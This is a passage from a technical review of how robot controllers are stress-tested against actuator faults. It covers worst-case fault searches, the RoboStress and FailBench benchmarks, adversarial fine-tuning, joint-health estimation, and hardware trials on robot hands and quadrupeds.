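| 3 | +0.33 | +0.45 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.47 |

The only reduction in torque is 1%. According to Otomo and colleagues, the extra torque in leg 4, which does most of the walking, pushes the robot upwards too hard and tends to make it fall. The result applies to a robot whose motors are too strong for its controller, and is little evidence of how a robot with worn-out motors would behave.

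A year earlier, the same group had treated extra torque as the easy condition. One of the training schedules that Okamoto and colleagues tried, which they called "easy2hard", began with k = 1.5 in one leg and moved gradually to lower values. The two papers can both be right, because one over-strong leg unbalances the robot less than three do. Okamoto and colleagues also barely penalized effort, while the reward in the later search has a substantial effort penalty, so some of the harm measured in that search may come from the larger penalty.

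A tester can correct the mismatch by setting separate limits for losses and gains, for example −1 ≤ δ_i ≤ 0.1. The only changes to differential evolution are to draw its first candidates from the new range and clip to that range.

The joint-health model that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 corresponds to the limits −1 ≤ δ_i ≤ 0. A neural network estimates each joint's health from the last ten steps of observations and commands, so the controller can shift work to healthier joints. In their tests, a degraded joint had a health of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. On a simulated walker with six joints, these levels give 1,545 combinations with at most three degraded joints, few enough to simulate every one. The lowest score would be the worst case on that grid, apart from noise, but Zhang and colleagues report averages. They also report that the controller with health estimates beat an ordinary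 one in 92.3% of the walker's conditions.

The quadruped Go2 and the two-legged Cassie are position-controlled. Setting a joint's health to 0.5 on these robots halves its movement from its default angle but leaves its strength unchanged, which is not how a weak motor behaves. All of these tests were run in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints, delays and time-varying degradation to future work.

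### How often real actuators fail

To set realistic limits, a tester needs to know which faults occur in service, how often and how severely. Very little of this information is available, and *Failing Gracefully* calls the scarcity of real-world data from service robots a major bottleneck. The classifications it reviews separate physical failures from human errors, and failures that can be repaired in the field from those that cannot. These classifications help a tester list faults but not decide how much weight to give each one.

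For industrial arms, researchers know more about how joints wear than about how many fail. Lee and colleagues cite 2014 work by Bittencourt and Axelsson on identifying wear in a robot joint from its friction, which also changes with load and temperature. For legged robots, *FT-WBC* argues that a quadruped with an arm often has to hold a tilted posture for a long time, which loads particular leg joints and raises the risk of overheating. It gives no temperature measurements or failure counts to show how large that risk is.

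Lee and colleagues compared two real AgileX Piper arms, one new and one used for a year. The gap between commanded and executed motion averaged 32.9% of the command on the new arm and 35.0% on the older one. In their simulation, the gap was 23.4% without faults and 48.2% with every joint aged. They measured the real and simulated gaps in different units, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, simulated ageing roughly doubled the gap, while the older arm's gap was only about 6% larger than the new arm's. This suggests that the simulated wear is far more severe than the older arm's. Even the difference between the real arms may not be due to wear, since any two arms differ somewhat.

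Without better data, researchers choose round numbers for the severity of faults. *FT-WBC* tests joints with 10% of their torque and with none, and Lee and colleagues double the friction and multiply the backlash by 15. Adaptive stress testing also requires testers to weight faults by their likelihood, which they can't do without failure rates.

### RoboStress

Lee and colleagues built RoboStress, a simulation benchmark released in September 2026, to test vision-language-action models with physical fault models instead of noise. It simulates a seven-joint arm on the 40 household tasks of LIBERO. The policy commands a hand movement 20 times a second, and a low-level controller converts each command into joint torques, recalculating them 500 times a second. RoboStress adds the friction and gravity errors to those torques. It adds backlash and compliance to the joint positions just before the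 simulator computes the next motion.

Applying the perturbations at the joints makes the errors more realistic, because a small error at the shoulder moves the hand farther when the arm is stretched out than when it is folded. Noise added directly to the hand's commands, as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, does not vary with the arm's position in this way. The simulation is easier than a real arm in one respect, because the policy receives the hand's true position and orientation, including the effects of play and flexing. A real arm usually calculates the hand's position from sensors in its joints, and sensors on the motor side of the gears would not detect the play or flexing.

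RoboStress has seven scenarios. The table gives success rates in percent for π0, its successor π0.5, and π0.5 after two kinds of robustness training. Each figure is a mean over 20 episodes per task and three random seeds.

| Scenario | What changes | π0.5 | π0.5, domain randomization | π0.5, adversarial training | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | All four errors off | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 91.1 |
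| Heavy payload | Gravity error × 4 and stiffness ÷ 5 while holding an object | 44.1 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| Thermal drift, friction | Friction rises from × 1.5 to × 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Thermal drift, backlash | Backlash rises from × 5 to × 15 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 75.5 |
| Aged transmission | Friction × 2 and backlash × 15 in all joints | 33.2 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Aged joints, all seven | The same, with stiffness ÷ 5 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 23.0 |
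| Aged joints, shoulder | The same, in the three joints nearest the base | 43.9 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 34.5 |
| Aged joint, elbow | The same, in one joint | 55.6 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| Average of the seven scenarios | | 49.1 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 41.7 |

A policy that almost never fails on a perfect arm fails about half the time on these imperfect ones. Wear in the elbow alone lowers π0.5's success rate by about 41 points. Domain randomization and adversarial training don't help much on average, and both make π0 slightly worse. The domain randomization added Gaussian noise to the hand's commands, and the adversarial training, the RobustVLA method of Guo and colleagues, added worst-case errors of up to 0.03 to the policy's actions. Neither included a joint that sticks or sags. Lee and colleagues instead propose to keep updating the policy during operation, using the gap between commanded and executed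 motion. This raised π0.5's average success rate to 56.6% and also improved success on two physical arms.

The fault-free arm is unrealistically good, which makes the drop look somewhat larger than it should. RoboStress adds no friction, backlash, flexing or gravity error to that arm, but every scenario includes normal levels of the errors it does not increase. π0.5 loses only 14 points in the backlash scenario, which combines severe backlash with normal friction, flexing and gravity error, so the normal imperfections probably account for no more than that in the other scenarios.

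Lee and colleagues also applied each error to π0 separately, at full strength in all joints. Its success rate fell to 21.1% with gravity error, 36.8% with friction, 68.0% with backlash and 74.1% with compliance. This ranking depends on the chosen strengths, and nobody has shown that quadrupling the gravity error is as likely or as physically severe as dividing the stiffness by five.

The size of an error poorly predicted how much harm it did, so limiting every fault to the same ε does not make the faults equally serious. π0's executed motion differed from the commanded motion by 46.1% in the backlash scenario and by 38.7% with an aged transmission. Yet π0 completed 75.5% of its tasks with backlash and 26.8% with the aged transmission.

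Success rates also fall unevenly as faults become more severe. In a separate test with five severity levels, π0.5 with the online updates succeeded 92.4% of the time under the mildest backlash scenario, where friction is normal. Its success rate fell to 65.2% with friction 50% above normal and 60.5% with friction doubled, so most of the drop had occurred by the 50% increase. Under a heavy payload, success fell from 84.3% at the mildest level to 56.8% at full strength.

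Lee and colleagues set every RoboStress scenario by hand rather than searching for the worst fault. A search over four error types in each of seven joints would involve 28 numbers, and differential evolution failed on Humanoid with only 17. Using one number per error type for the whole arm would reduce the 28 to four, though simulating a large policy would still be slow.

### The check against a real payload

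Lee and colleagues compared one scenario, the heavy payload, with a physical arm. They replayed a recorded pick-and-place movement three times on a six-joint Piper arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and measured how far the hand strayed from its path in an unloaded replay. They adjusted the payload parameters until the simulated deviations matched the measured ones. They then replayed the task in simulation from ten starting layouts, once with the adjusted model and once with Gaussian noise on the commands.

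The adjusted model reproduced the rise in deviation after the arm grasped the bowl. Its curve was also closer to the real one than the noise curve was, as measured by dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of curves while allowing for differences in timing.

This is evidence that the model can describe a real payload, but not that it can predict one, because its parameters had been fitted to measurements from the same arm. The comparison with Gaussian noise was also an easy one, since the noise has the same strength before and after the grasp and could not have produced the rise at any setting. A harder comparison would fit a fixed factor 1 + δ, applied from the grasp onward, to the same measurements and then test both models with a different weight. A payload is also an unusual example of an actuator fault, since the motors are working normally. The check did not cover friction,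 backlash or ageing, so the results for aged joints rely on the general reputation of the equations and on parameters that have not been confirmed on a worn arm.

### FailBench

FailBench, the simulation framework behind *Failing Gracefully* (August 2026), offers seven actuator failures:

- complete shutdown
- a loose joint, with less damping and control
- a restricted range of motion
- partial loss of control
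- gradual loss of control
- a joint stuck at its current position
- increased friction

Only the partial and gradual losses resemble scaling by the factor 1 + δ. Each failure has four levels of severity, from minor to critical, and can affect one joint, several joints or the whole robot.

FailBench also includes failures of sensors, grippers and the power supply. A drop in supply voltage matters in a worst-case test because it could weaken all the motors together. If a tester draws Ant's eight values of δ independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, all eight are negative in only one of every 256 draws on average, and roughly equal losses are much rarer. A tester who wants to cover power faults should therefore add a single factor shared by every joint.

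*Failing Gracefully* says that changing motor gains and joint limits inside the simulator makes the failures match real ones, but it includes no comparison with hardware. In its experiment, the simulated arm drops the object it is carrying at a random moment in about a quarter of runs, but no joints break. The experiment compares the harm predicted for four paths with the harm in 60 simulated runs of each. The path with the second-lowest predicted harm was the second most harmful, though with only about 15 drops per path, this could be chance. For now, FailBench is more useful as a ready-made list of faults than as evidence of their effects.

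### The objection that the faults are unrealistic

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, argue that a stress test should use situations the robot might meet. They criticise an earlier evolutionary search over joint torques, which by their description is the one by Otomo and colleagues. They object that "extreme joint torque failures are uncommon in real-world settings", and that the search used the simplified Ant model without any check on a physical robot.

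Shi and colleagues tried to keep the perturbations realistic in their tests on the quadruped ANYmal. They let an adversary falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees, because motion-capture measurements on a walking robot had shown errors of almost that size. They also limited how quickly the false readings could change, and they left out errors in the joint-angle sensors, which are negligible in modern robots. But they did not test motor faults, and they give no figures for how uncommon severe motor faults are. No one has published a comparable measurement to support the choice of ε in the actuator searches.

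The exact fault does not need to be likely, because Otomo and colleagues set out to find the most vulnerable joint, not to predict which faults will occur. The final candidates concentrated on one hip and ankle, so an engineer would know which leg to strengthen or monitor more closely.

Shi and colleagues are right that the result on Ant does not estimate risk. Seven of its eight motors are stronger than intended, six of them by a third or more, which is an unlikely way for a robot to age. The description "extreme" is less convincing, because Ant's reward already fell sharply at ε = 0.3. For a single joint, a dead motor is also a harsher fault than any the search allowed, and *FT-WBC* and many other fault-tolerance studies test for it.

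The reply is right that a weak point can be worth knowing about even when the probability of the fault is unknown. However, it assumes that the leg most sensitive to extra torque is also the most sensitive to lost torque, which Otomo and colleagues did not test. Repeating the search with every δ_i between −1 and 0 would show whether this holds for Ant. If the candidates clustered on the same hip and ankle, the diagnosis would also apply to worn motors, whereas a cluster on another leg would mean that the original finding mainly concerns motors stronger than the controller expects.

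## Does a controller trained against the worst fault also withstand other faults?

A tester can try only a few kinds of fault. Passing a test on one kind is weak evidence that the robot will withstand the others, unless training against that kind also protects the robot from them.

The tilt example shows how a controller trained against the worst fault can fail under other faults. Suppose the controller issues the command u = −kx, where the gain k sets how strongly it reacts (k was 1 in the earlier sections). Each step then multiplies the tilt by 1.2 − (1 + δ)k, and the tilt shrinks toward zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

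| Controller | Half torque (δ = −0.5) | Healthy motor | 50% extra torque (δ = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, k = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Compromise, k = 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Tuned for half torque, k = 2.4 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

Half torque is the worst fault for the original controller. A controller tuned for that fault alone removes the tilt in a single step when the motor is weak, but it tips the robot over when the motor is healthy. A controller tuned as a compromise between the two conditions handles both equally well but fails when the motor is too strong, a fault the original handled easily. Repeating only the half-torque test would show an improvement for both retuned controllers and miss these failures.

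### Adversarial fine-tuning

In their 2025 work, Ayabe and colleagues trained simulated robots against the worst faults in three stages:

1. They trained a controller offline on expert recordings for 5 million steps with TD3+BC, which penalizes commands that depart from the recorded ones.
2. They ran differential evolution against this controller and stored the harmful faults it found. Searching in advance avoids a new search after every training update.
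3. They trained the controller online for another million steps, without the penalty, and applied a stored fault with probability q. They set q to 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned controllers with random faults and with no faults, and trained others from scratch under worst-case faults. In the table, a controller that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each figure is a mean over 500 episodes from five training runs, with the same ε as in their earlier tests.

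| Robot | Test | Offline only | From scratch, worst-case faults | Fine-tuned, no faults | Fine-tuned, random faults | Fine-tuned, worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No fault | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Worst-case | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | No fault | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
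| HalfCheetah | Random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst-case | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | No fault | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Worst-case | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

On all three robots, the controller trained on random faults did best under random faults, and likewise for worst-case faults. But the controller fine-tuned without faults never did best when the robot had no faults.

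Online training raises most scores even without faults, so the fairest measure of carry-over is the gain over fine-tuning without faults. By that measure, training on random faults improved worst-case scores 40% to 75% as much as training on worst-case faults did. Training on worst-case faults improved the random-fault score only on Hopper, from 78.5 to 89.3. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah, and the score on Ant was slightly lower. Hopper has only three joints, and its worst fault resembles many of the random ones, so its result may not be the sign of general robustness that Ayabe and colleagues take it to be.

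Fine-tuning on random faults also beat fine-tuning without faults in all nine rows. A designer who doesn't know which faults to expect would probably do better to fine-tune on random faults than on worst-case ones, unless the worst case matters far more than the average.

The controllers trained from scratch are a weak comparison on HalfCheetah and Ant. They scored about 34 without any fault, so they had hardly learned to run.

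It is also unclear when faults occurred during fine-tuning. Ayabe and colleagues describe q as the chance that an episode has a fault, but their pseudocode redraws whether a fault is present at every time step. With q = 0.1, Ant would have a lasting fault in one episode out of ten under the description, but an intermittent fault in every episode, active for about a tenth of the steps, under the pseudocode.

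### Testing against an outdated worst case

Ayabe and colleagues tested the fine-tuned controller on new worst-case faults, but they generated these faults, like the training faults, against the pre-trained controller. Fine-tuning changes the robot's gait, so a different fault may now be the most harmful.

Their longer runs confirm this. After 3 million steps of fine-tuning with a gradually adjusted q, Ant scored 118.5 under the supposed worst-case faults but only 110.1 under random faults with the same limit ε. Since the random faults did more harm on average, some of them must be worse than the supposed worst case. HalfCheetah showed the same pattern under a second schedule for q, scoring 76.4 under the supposed worst-case faults and 74.0 under random ones.

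The worst-case scores therefore show that fine-tuning fixed the old weakness, but they overstate how well the new controller would do in its own worst case. They may also be too high for the controllers fine-tuned without faults, since a changed gait alone can make an old fault less harmful. A fair test would run differential evolution again on every fine-tuned controller, which would take another 360,000 episodes for each Ant.

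### From fixed faults to varying ones

Ayabe and colleagues also trained controllers on faults that change at every time step. Their program computes each perturbation with five small gradient steps, each of which lowers the critic's estimate of future reward (the critic is the network that predicts the reward an action will lead to). It then clips the result to the limit ε. The scores after 3 million steps were:

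| Robot | Test | Offline only | Fine-tuned on fixed faults | Fine-tuned on varying faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No fault | 111.1 | 97.5 | 79.2 |
| Hopper | Fixed | 13.7 | 81.5 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | Varying | 11.8 | 73.0 | 85.1 |
| HalfCheetah | No fault | 96.6 | 93.0 | 70.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 12.1 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Varying | 35.2 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Ant | No fault | 119.9 | 130.8 | 130.4 |
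| Ant | Fixed | −21.0 | 118.5 | 103.1 |
| Ant | Varying | 72.1 | 49.6 | 97.1 |

On Ant, training against fixed faults made the controller worse at handling varying ones, lowering its score from 72.1 to 49.6. Testing only with fixed faults would have missed this, because the score under those faults rose from −21.0 to 118.5. Training against varying faults transferred much better, bringing Ant's score under fixed faults to 103.1, but on HalfCheetah the fault-free score fell by 26 points. The fixed-fault runs used an adaptive schedule for q, which may partly explain their better fault-free scores.

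The varying faults were not close to the worst possible. They did less harm than the fixed faults on the offline controllers for HalfCheetah and Ant, even though a varying fault could have done the same harm by copying the fixed one. A stronger search might have changed the varying-fault scores considerably.

Physical mechanisms differ even more from altered commands. In RoboStress, for example, adversarial training on small action errors hardly helped π0.5 withstand friction, backlash and heavy loads.

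### Why recordings alone do not teach compensation

In 2024, before turning to online training, Ayabe and colleagues tried to make controllers robust with offline training alone. They multiplied every action in the expert recordings by 1 + δ, left the rewards and next states unchanged, and used three offline methods to train controllers on the altered data. All tests, including those on Ant, used ε = 0.3. The table shows the mean reward over the three methods.

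| Robot | Recordings | No fault | Random fault | Worst-case fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Original | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Randomly perturbed | 2,525 | 1,619 | 444 |
| Hopper | Adversarially perturbed | 454 | 523 | 333 |
| HalfCheetah | Original | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Randomly perturbed | 8,687 | 6,260 | 437 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarially perturbed | 857 | 1,805 | 21 |
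| Ant | Original | 4,467 | 4,008 | 1,689 |
| Ant | Randomly perturbed | 4,438 | 3,982 | 2,036 |
| Ant | Adversarially perturbed | 1,069 | 1,459 | 233 |

Random perturbation changed little on Hopper and Ant and made HalfCheetah worse. Adversarial perturbation ruined the controllers even on healthy robots.

Ayabe and colleagues explain that the altered recordings contain the perturbed actions but not their outcomes. Suppose the expert commanded 0.5 and the robot took a good step. With δ = −0.3, the altered recording pairs that good step with a command of 0.35, and a controller trained on it learns to command 0.35. If the motor then loses 30% of its torque, the joint receives 0.245. To compensate for the loss, the controller needed to raise its command to 0.71, but training taught it to lower the command instead.

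A controller trained on adversarially perturbed recordings moves a healthy robot roughly as the expert would move a faulty one. Random faults sometimes cancel part of this learned error, which is probably why all three robots scored higher with a random fault than with none.

Dividing the recorded commands by 1 + δ would have made the data consistent. A robot with δ = −0.3 that receives a command of 0.71 executes 0.5, so the recorded reward and next state would be correct. This would work only where the larger command is within the actuator's range, and the controller would overshoot on a healthy robot unless it had information about which fault was present. Ayabe and colleagues did not try this correction.

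In 2025, Ayabe and colleagues stated the difficulty as a lemma. Conservative offline methods keep D(π, π_β), a measure of how far the learned policy π departs from the policy π_β that produced the recordings, at or below some limit d. If performing well under a fault requires commands farther than d from the recorded behaviour in some states, a method that enforces the limit cannot generally be expected to learn those commands from the recordings alone.

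This is close to a restatement of the limit, so its strength depends on whether compensating for a fault requires such distant commands. A mild fault may not require them, and Ayabe and colleagues accept that recordings could be enough if they already include compensating actions. But they argue that worst-case faults tend to require actions that did badly on the healthy robot, and an expert's recordings contain few of those.

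The controllers' lack of experience with faulty motors probably matters more than the penalty for departing from the recordings. Controllers fine-tuned online with the penalty improved more slowly than those fine-tuned without it, but ended only slightly worse.

### The cost on a healthy robot

Early work found both gains and losses in fault-free performance. In 2019, Tessler and colleagues reported that controllers trained against an adversary did better than ordinary ones on most MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances. To find out why, they trained controllers that acted undisturbed but still learned from the adversary's effect on the estimated rewards. Most of the improvement remained for the type of adversary that blends its actions with the controller's, so it came from the training objective. The improvement disappeared for the type that replaces the controller's actions, so in that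 case the robot also had to experience the disturbances. The adversary's interference can help the robot explore by taking it into situations it would otherwise never have tried.

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained controllers for the simulated Lunar Lander against the myopic attack from the same research group. They trained seven controllers for each version of the attack, over 15,000 episodes. On their reward scale, a score above 2.5 means the lander landed with its engines off, a score between 1 and 2.5 usually means it landed with its engines still running, and a lower score means it crashed or flew out of the frame.

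| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 (concentrated), 0.60 (spread) |
| Against an attack concentrated on one actuator | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Against an attack spread over both actuators | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Training against the concentrated attack did not lower the fault-free score on average, while training against the spread attack lowered it by about a fifth. Both groups of hardened controllers scored higher under attack than without it, which suggests they had come to rely on the disturbance. Tan and colleagues tested each group only against the attack it had trained on, so their results don't show whether either group would withstand other faults.

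Okamoto and colleagues found in 2021 that the order of the faults matters. They trained Ant from scratch, multiplying the torque of one randomly chosen leg by k in each episode. Drawing k uniformly between 0 and 1.5 throughout training gave a worse controller than training without faults, on both healthy and damaged robots. The controller that did best on both began training with a dead leg (k = 0), and k increased by 0.01 each time its average reward passed a threshold.

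This is the opposite of the usual easy-to-hard curriculum. Okamoto and colleagues suspected that training with a dead leg last damages the gait learned earlier, so they repeated the experiment with k between 0.5 and 1.5. Controllers trained from easy to hard improved, as did those trained on uniformly drawn faults. The robots could then walk with a severely weakened leg even though they had never trained with one, so robustness to mild torque loss carried over to severe loss.

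Differences in training may explain why their result with uniform faults was poor and the 2025 result with random fine-tuning was good. Their Ant had to learn to walk while one of its legs was sometimes disabled, whereas the 2025 controllers could already walk and faced no fault worse than a 50% loss.

Ayabe and colleagues tried to limit the cost by adjusting how often faults occur. Their linear schedule raises q by a constant amount at each update. Their adaptive schedule uses

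q ← q + η(R̄_n − R̄_{n−1}), with R̄_n = βR_n + (1 − β)R̄_{n−1}

where R_n is the latest test score, R̄_n a smoothed version of it, and η and β are constants. The program keeps q between 0 and 1. Apart from that limit, the increases add up to η times the total change in the smoothed score, so q simply follows the score. If more faults make the controller worse, q falls again.

A change in q of at most ΔJ/L provably does not lower the expected reward, where ΔJ is the improvement from the latest round of training and L is an upper bound on how fast the reward changes with q. Nobody knows L for a walking robot, so the result supports making small changes in q but does not determine how small they should be.

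After 3 million steps, the two schedules were within 3 points of each other on the worst-case test. On the healthy robot, the adaptive schedule scored 97.5 on Hopper against 76.5 for the linear one, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah, and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the linear schedule's lower scores to a training memory that fills up with faulty episodes. The Hopper result is unreliable because the adaptive schedule's fault-free score there was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million, and the linear schedule was ahead at 2 million.

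They also repeated the procedure with a controller pre-trained with IQL. Its worst-case score on Hopper rose from 15.8 to 66.9, but its fault-free score fell from 107.6 to 73.6. On HalfCheetah and Ant, both scores rose. The loss in fault-free performance therefore depends strongly on the robot and is largest for Hopper, which has to balance on one leg.

### Estimating the fault instead

A controller can avoid the compromise if it adjusts its gain to the fault. In the tilt example, setting k = 1.2/(1 + δ) removes the tilt in one step for every δ. The controller can calculate δ from a single step, because (1 + δ) = (x′ − 1.2x)/u. But a wrong estimate is dangerous. If the controller estimates half torque for a healthy motor, it sets k = 2.4 and tips the robot over.

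Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to robots with 6 to 12 joints in their joint-health controller. Its health estimator learns from the true values that the simulator supplies during training, but after deployment the controller receives only the estimates. They compared it with an ordinary controller and with one trained on degraded joints but given no estimates. The table gives mean rewards for the walking robots and success rates for the arm, all with degraded joints.

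| Robot and task | Ordinary | Trained on faults, no estimate | Trained on faults, with estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
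| Arm, opening drawers and doors | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training on faults helped a little on most tasks, and adding the health estimate helped much more. This is good evidence that a controller can adapt within one family of faults. Some of the gain may come from the estimator's memory of the last ten steps, which could help a controller even without a health estimate.

The result does not show that adaptation carries over to other kinds of fault. In both training and testing, the faults multiplied the command by a number between 0 and 1, and the estimator can only output such numbers. If a joint jammed, no health value would describe it correctly, and the controller would act on whatever value the estimator produced.

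Okamoto and colleagues chose a single hardened controller because a system that detects every possible failure may become too complex to build. Their controller doesn't need to diagnose faults and can't be misled by a wrong diagnosis, but it has to use one way of walking for all faults. In 2020, Yang and colleagues instead told the controller which joints were stuck, which assumes that the robot has a reliable fault detector.

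Yang and colleagues trained their controller in simulation and also ran it on a physical robot. Ayabe, Tessler, Tan, Okamoto, Zhang and their colleagues obtained their training results only in simulation.

Estimation also takes time. At 50 commands per second, ten steps last 0.2 seconds, and the estimate partly reflects the healthy motor until the window contains enough steps with the fault. A joint's health also can't be estimated while it receives no command, since zero times any factor is zero. A legged robot whose motor fails in mid-stride may have to stay upright before it has a useful estimate, so an adaptive controller would probably still benefit from some training against sudden faults.

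## What happened when faults were tried on physical robots?

Researchers usually simulate faults on a physical robot by altering the controller's commands before they reach the undamaged motors. They seldom damage the robot itself. Altering commands is cheap, and the operator can remove the fault at once if the robot starts to fall. What the test can show depends on how closely the altered commands imitate a broken motor.

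### Ways to give a robot a faulty actuator

The simplest method scales the torque in software. In the 2023 experiments of *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios*, a program reduced the torque commands of a Unitree A1, a small quadruped, before sending them to the motors:

τ_applied = (1 − d) τ_desired

The degradation rate d runs from 0 for a healthy joint to 1 for a joint with no torque, so this is the test formula with δ = −d. On a robot whose motor electronics run the PD controller, multiplying both gains, k_p and k_d, by 1 − d has the same effect. Software can also raise the torque as long as the motor is below its torque limit. A tester could therefore apply almost any fault vector δ found by a search in simulation to a physical robot.

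Scaling changes only the motor's strength, so it adds no friction, play or heat. It also imitates a dead motor poorly, because a running motor noticeably damps the joint even when its commanded torque is zero. For that reason, *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* used d = 0.9 instead of d = 1 in its main hardware comparison.

A program can imitate a locked joint by holding the commanded angle nearly constant. In *FT-WBC*, the 0.05-radian limit on a locked joint applies to this command, so the joint itself can still move further under load. For example, if k_p is 40 Nm per radian, a steady load of 10 Nm pushes the joint 0.25 radians (14 degrees) away from its target. A joint with jammed gears would hardly move. The motor of a joint locked in software also heats up because it has to work to hold its position.

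A third method adds weight, as Lee and colleagues did with the 1 kg bowl in their RoboStress check. A joint that needs 25% more torque because of a load is about as overtaxed as one whose motor delivers 80% of its torque. But the tester can't choose which joints to overtax, since the robot's posture determines how they share the load. Unlike a weak motor, the weight also changes the robot's balance and inertia.

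A worn robot, such as the older of Lee and colleagues' two Piper arms, has realistic friction and play, in realistic proportions. But nobody knows those proportions, and the tester cannot set the friction and play, remove them or reproduce them on another robot. A worn robot also shows only one way a robot can age, so it would match the worst fault found by a search only by luck.

### Broken joints on a three-fingered hand

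In 2020, Yang and colleagues used a robot hand called D'Claw, which has to turn a valve from 0° to 180°. A trial succeeds if the valve passes 170°. They trained two controllers in simulation with soft actor-critic. The ordinary controller trained with all nine joints working, while the hardened one trained with broken joints, which the greedy search chose again after each batch of episodes. Both then ran on the physical hand without further training.

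A broken joint stays at a random angle, does not respond to commands, and has an angle sensor that reads zero. Yang and colleagues left out angles that make the task impossible, such as those at which a finger would certainly jam the valve. They broke at most two joints at a time because some combinations of three also make the task impossible. The hardened controller receives a list of the broken joints, and training without this list never produced a successful controller.

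The physical valve differed from the simulated one in its position and how it turned, and the hand had no camera to locate it. The ordinary controller could not finish the task even with every joint intact. The hardened controller coped with each single broken joint. The valve's angle changed differently over time depending on which joint was broken, which suggests that the controller had learned several ways to turn it.

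Yang and colleagues then tested each controller with every pair of joints broken, ten times in simulation and ten times on the hand. The 36 pairs made 360 hardware trials per controller. The hardened controller worked with most pairs broken, and its success rates were similar in simulation and on the hand. The ordinary controller failed with most pairs broken, and its simulated and physical results did not match. In simulation, it relied heavily on six of the nine joints, and damage to the other three made little difference.

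The results appear in charts, without an overall success rate. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one pair. A controller with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in 6 or more of ten trials about 97% of the time. The similarity between simulation and hardware is therefore better evidence about the whole set of pairs than about any single pair.

The ordinary controller failed even on an undamaged hand, so its hardware results can't be used to judge how well it tolerates broken joints. The simulated results are more useful for that because simulation has no sim-to-real gap. The hardened controller did better there too, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to handle damage as well as the gap. They did not test a controller trained on randomly chosen broken joints. Such a controller might have done equally well on the hand, since any varied training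 could make a controller less dependent on the exact behaviour of the simulated valve.

Yang and colleagues also tested a fault that neither controller had trained on, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the action. On the physical hand, the hardened controller succeeded in 23 of 30 episodes (76.67%) and the ordinary one in 3 of 30 (10.00%). The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the noise may not be the cause either, because the ordinary controller had already failed on the intact hand without noise. They give no noise-free success rate for the same 30-episode test, so we don't know how much harm the noise did.

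The second robot was D'Kitty, a small quadruped that had to walk to within 0.5 metres of a target. It was tested only in simulation, again with ten trials for every pair of broken joints. The hardened controller succeeded more often than the ordinary one, but the task was harder than turning a valve because a quadruped still needs its damaged leg for balance, while the hand can stop using a damaged finger. A fall also ended the attempt, and D'Kitty had no angle reading from the broken joint while it stood on that leg.

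### A learned attack on ANYmal

Shi and colleagues transferred an attack from a simulator to a physical quadruped, though it did not target the motors. They attacked a walking controller for ANYmal, a robot weighing about 50 kg. The winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves, had used this controller, which rarely failed in the field.

The adversary is a neural network that receives the same observations as the controller. Every 0.02 seconds, it could alter three things within fixed limits:

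- the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading, by up to 3° on each axis
- the operator's command, by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction and 0.5 radians per second of turning
- the outside force on each foot, up to 15 newtons per axis

None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per time step, so the tilt error needed at least 0.4 seconds to swing from −3° to +3°. To make the attack smoother still, Shi and colleagues penalised large weights in the adversary's network:

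maximise E[Σ_t γ^t (−1_alive + r_t)] − λ Π_i ‖W_i‖∞

1_alive is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for every step the robot survives. W_i holds the weights of the network's layer i. The product of their norms limits how sharply the attack can change when the robot's state changes slightly, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the learned attacks jumped between their extreme values.

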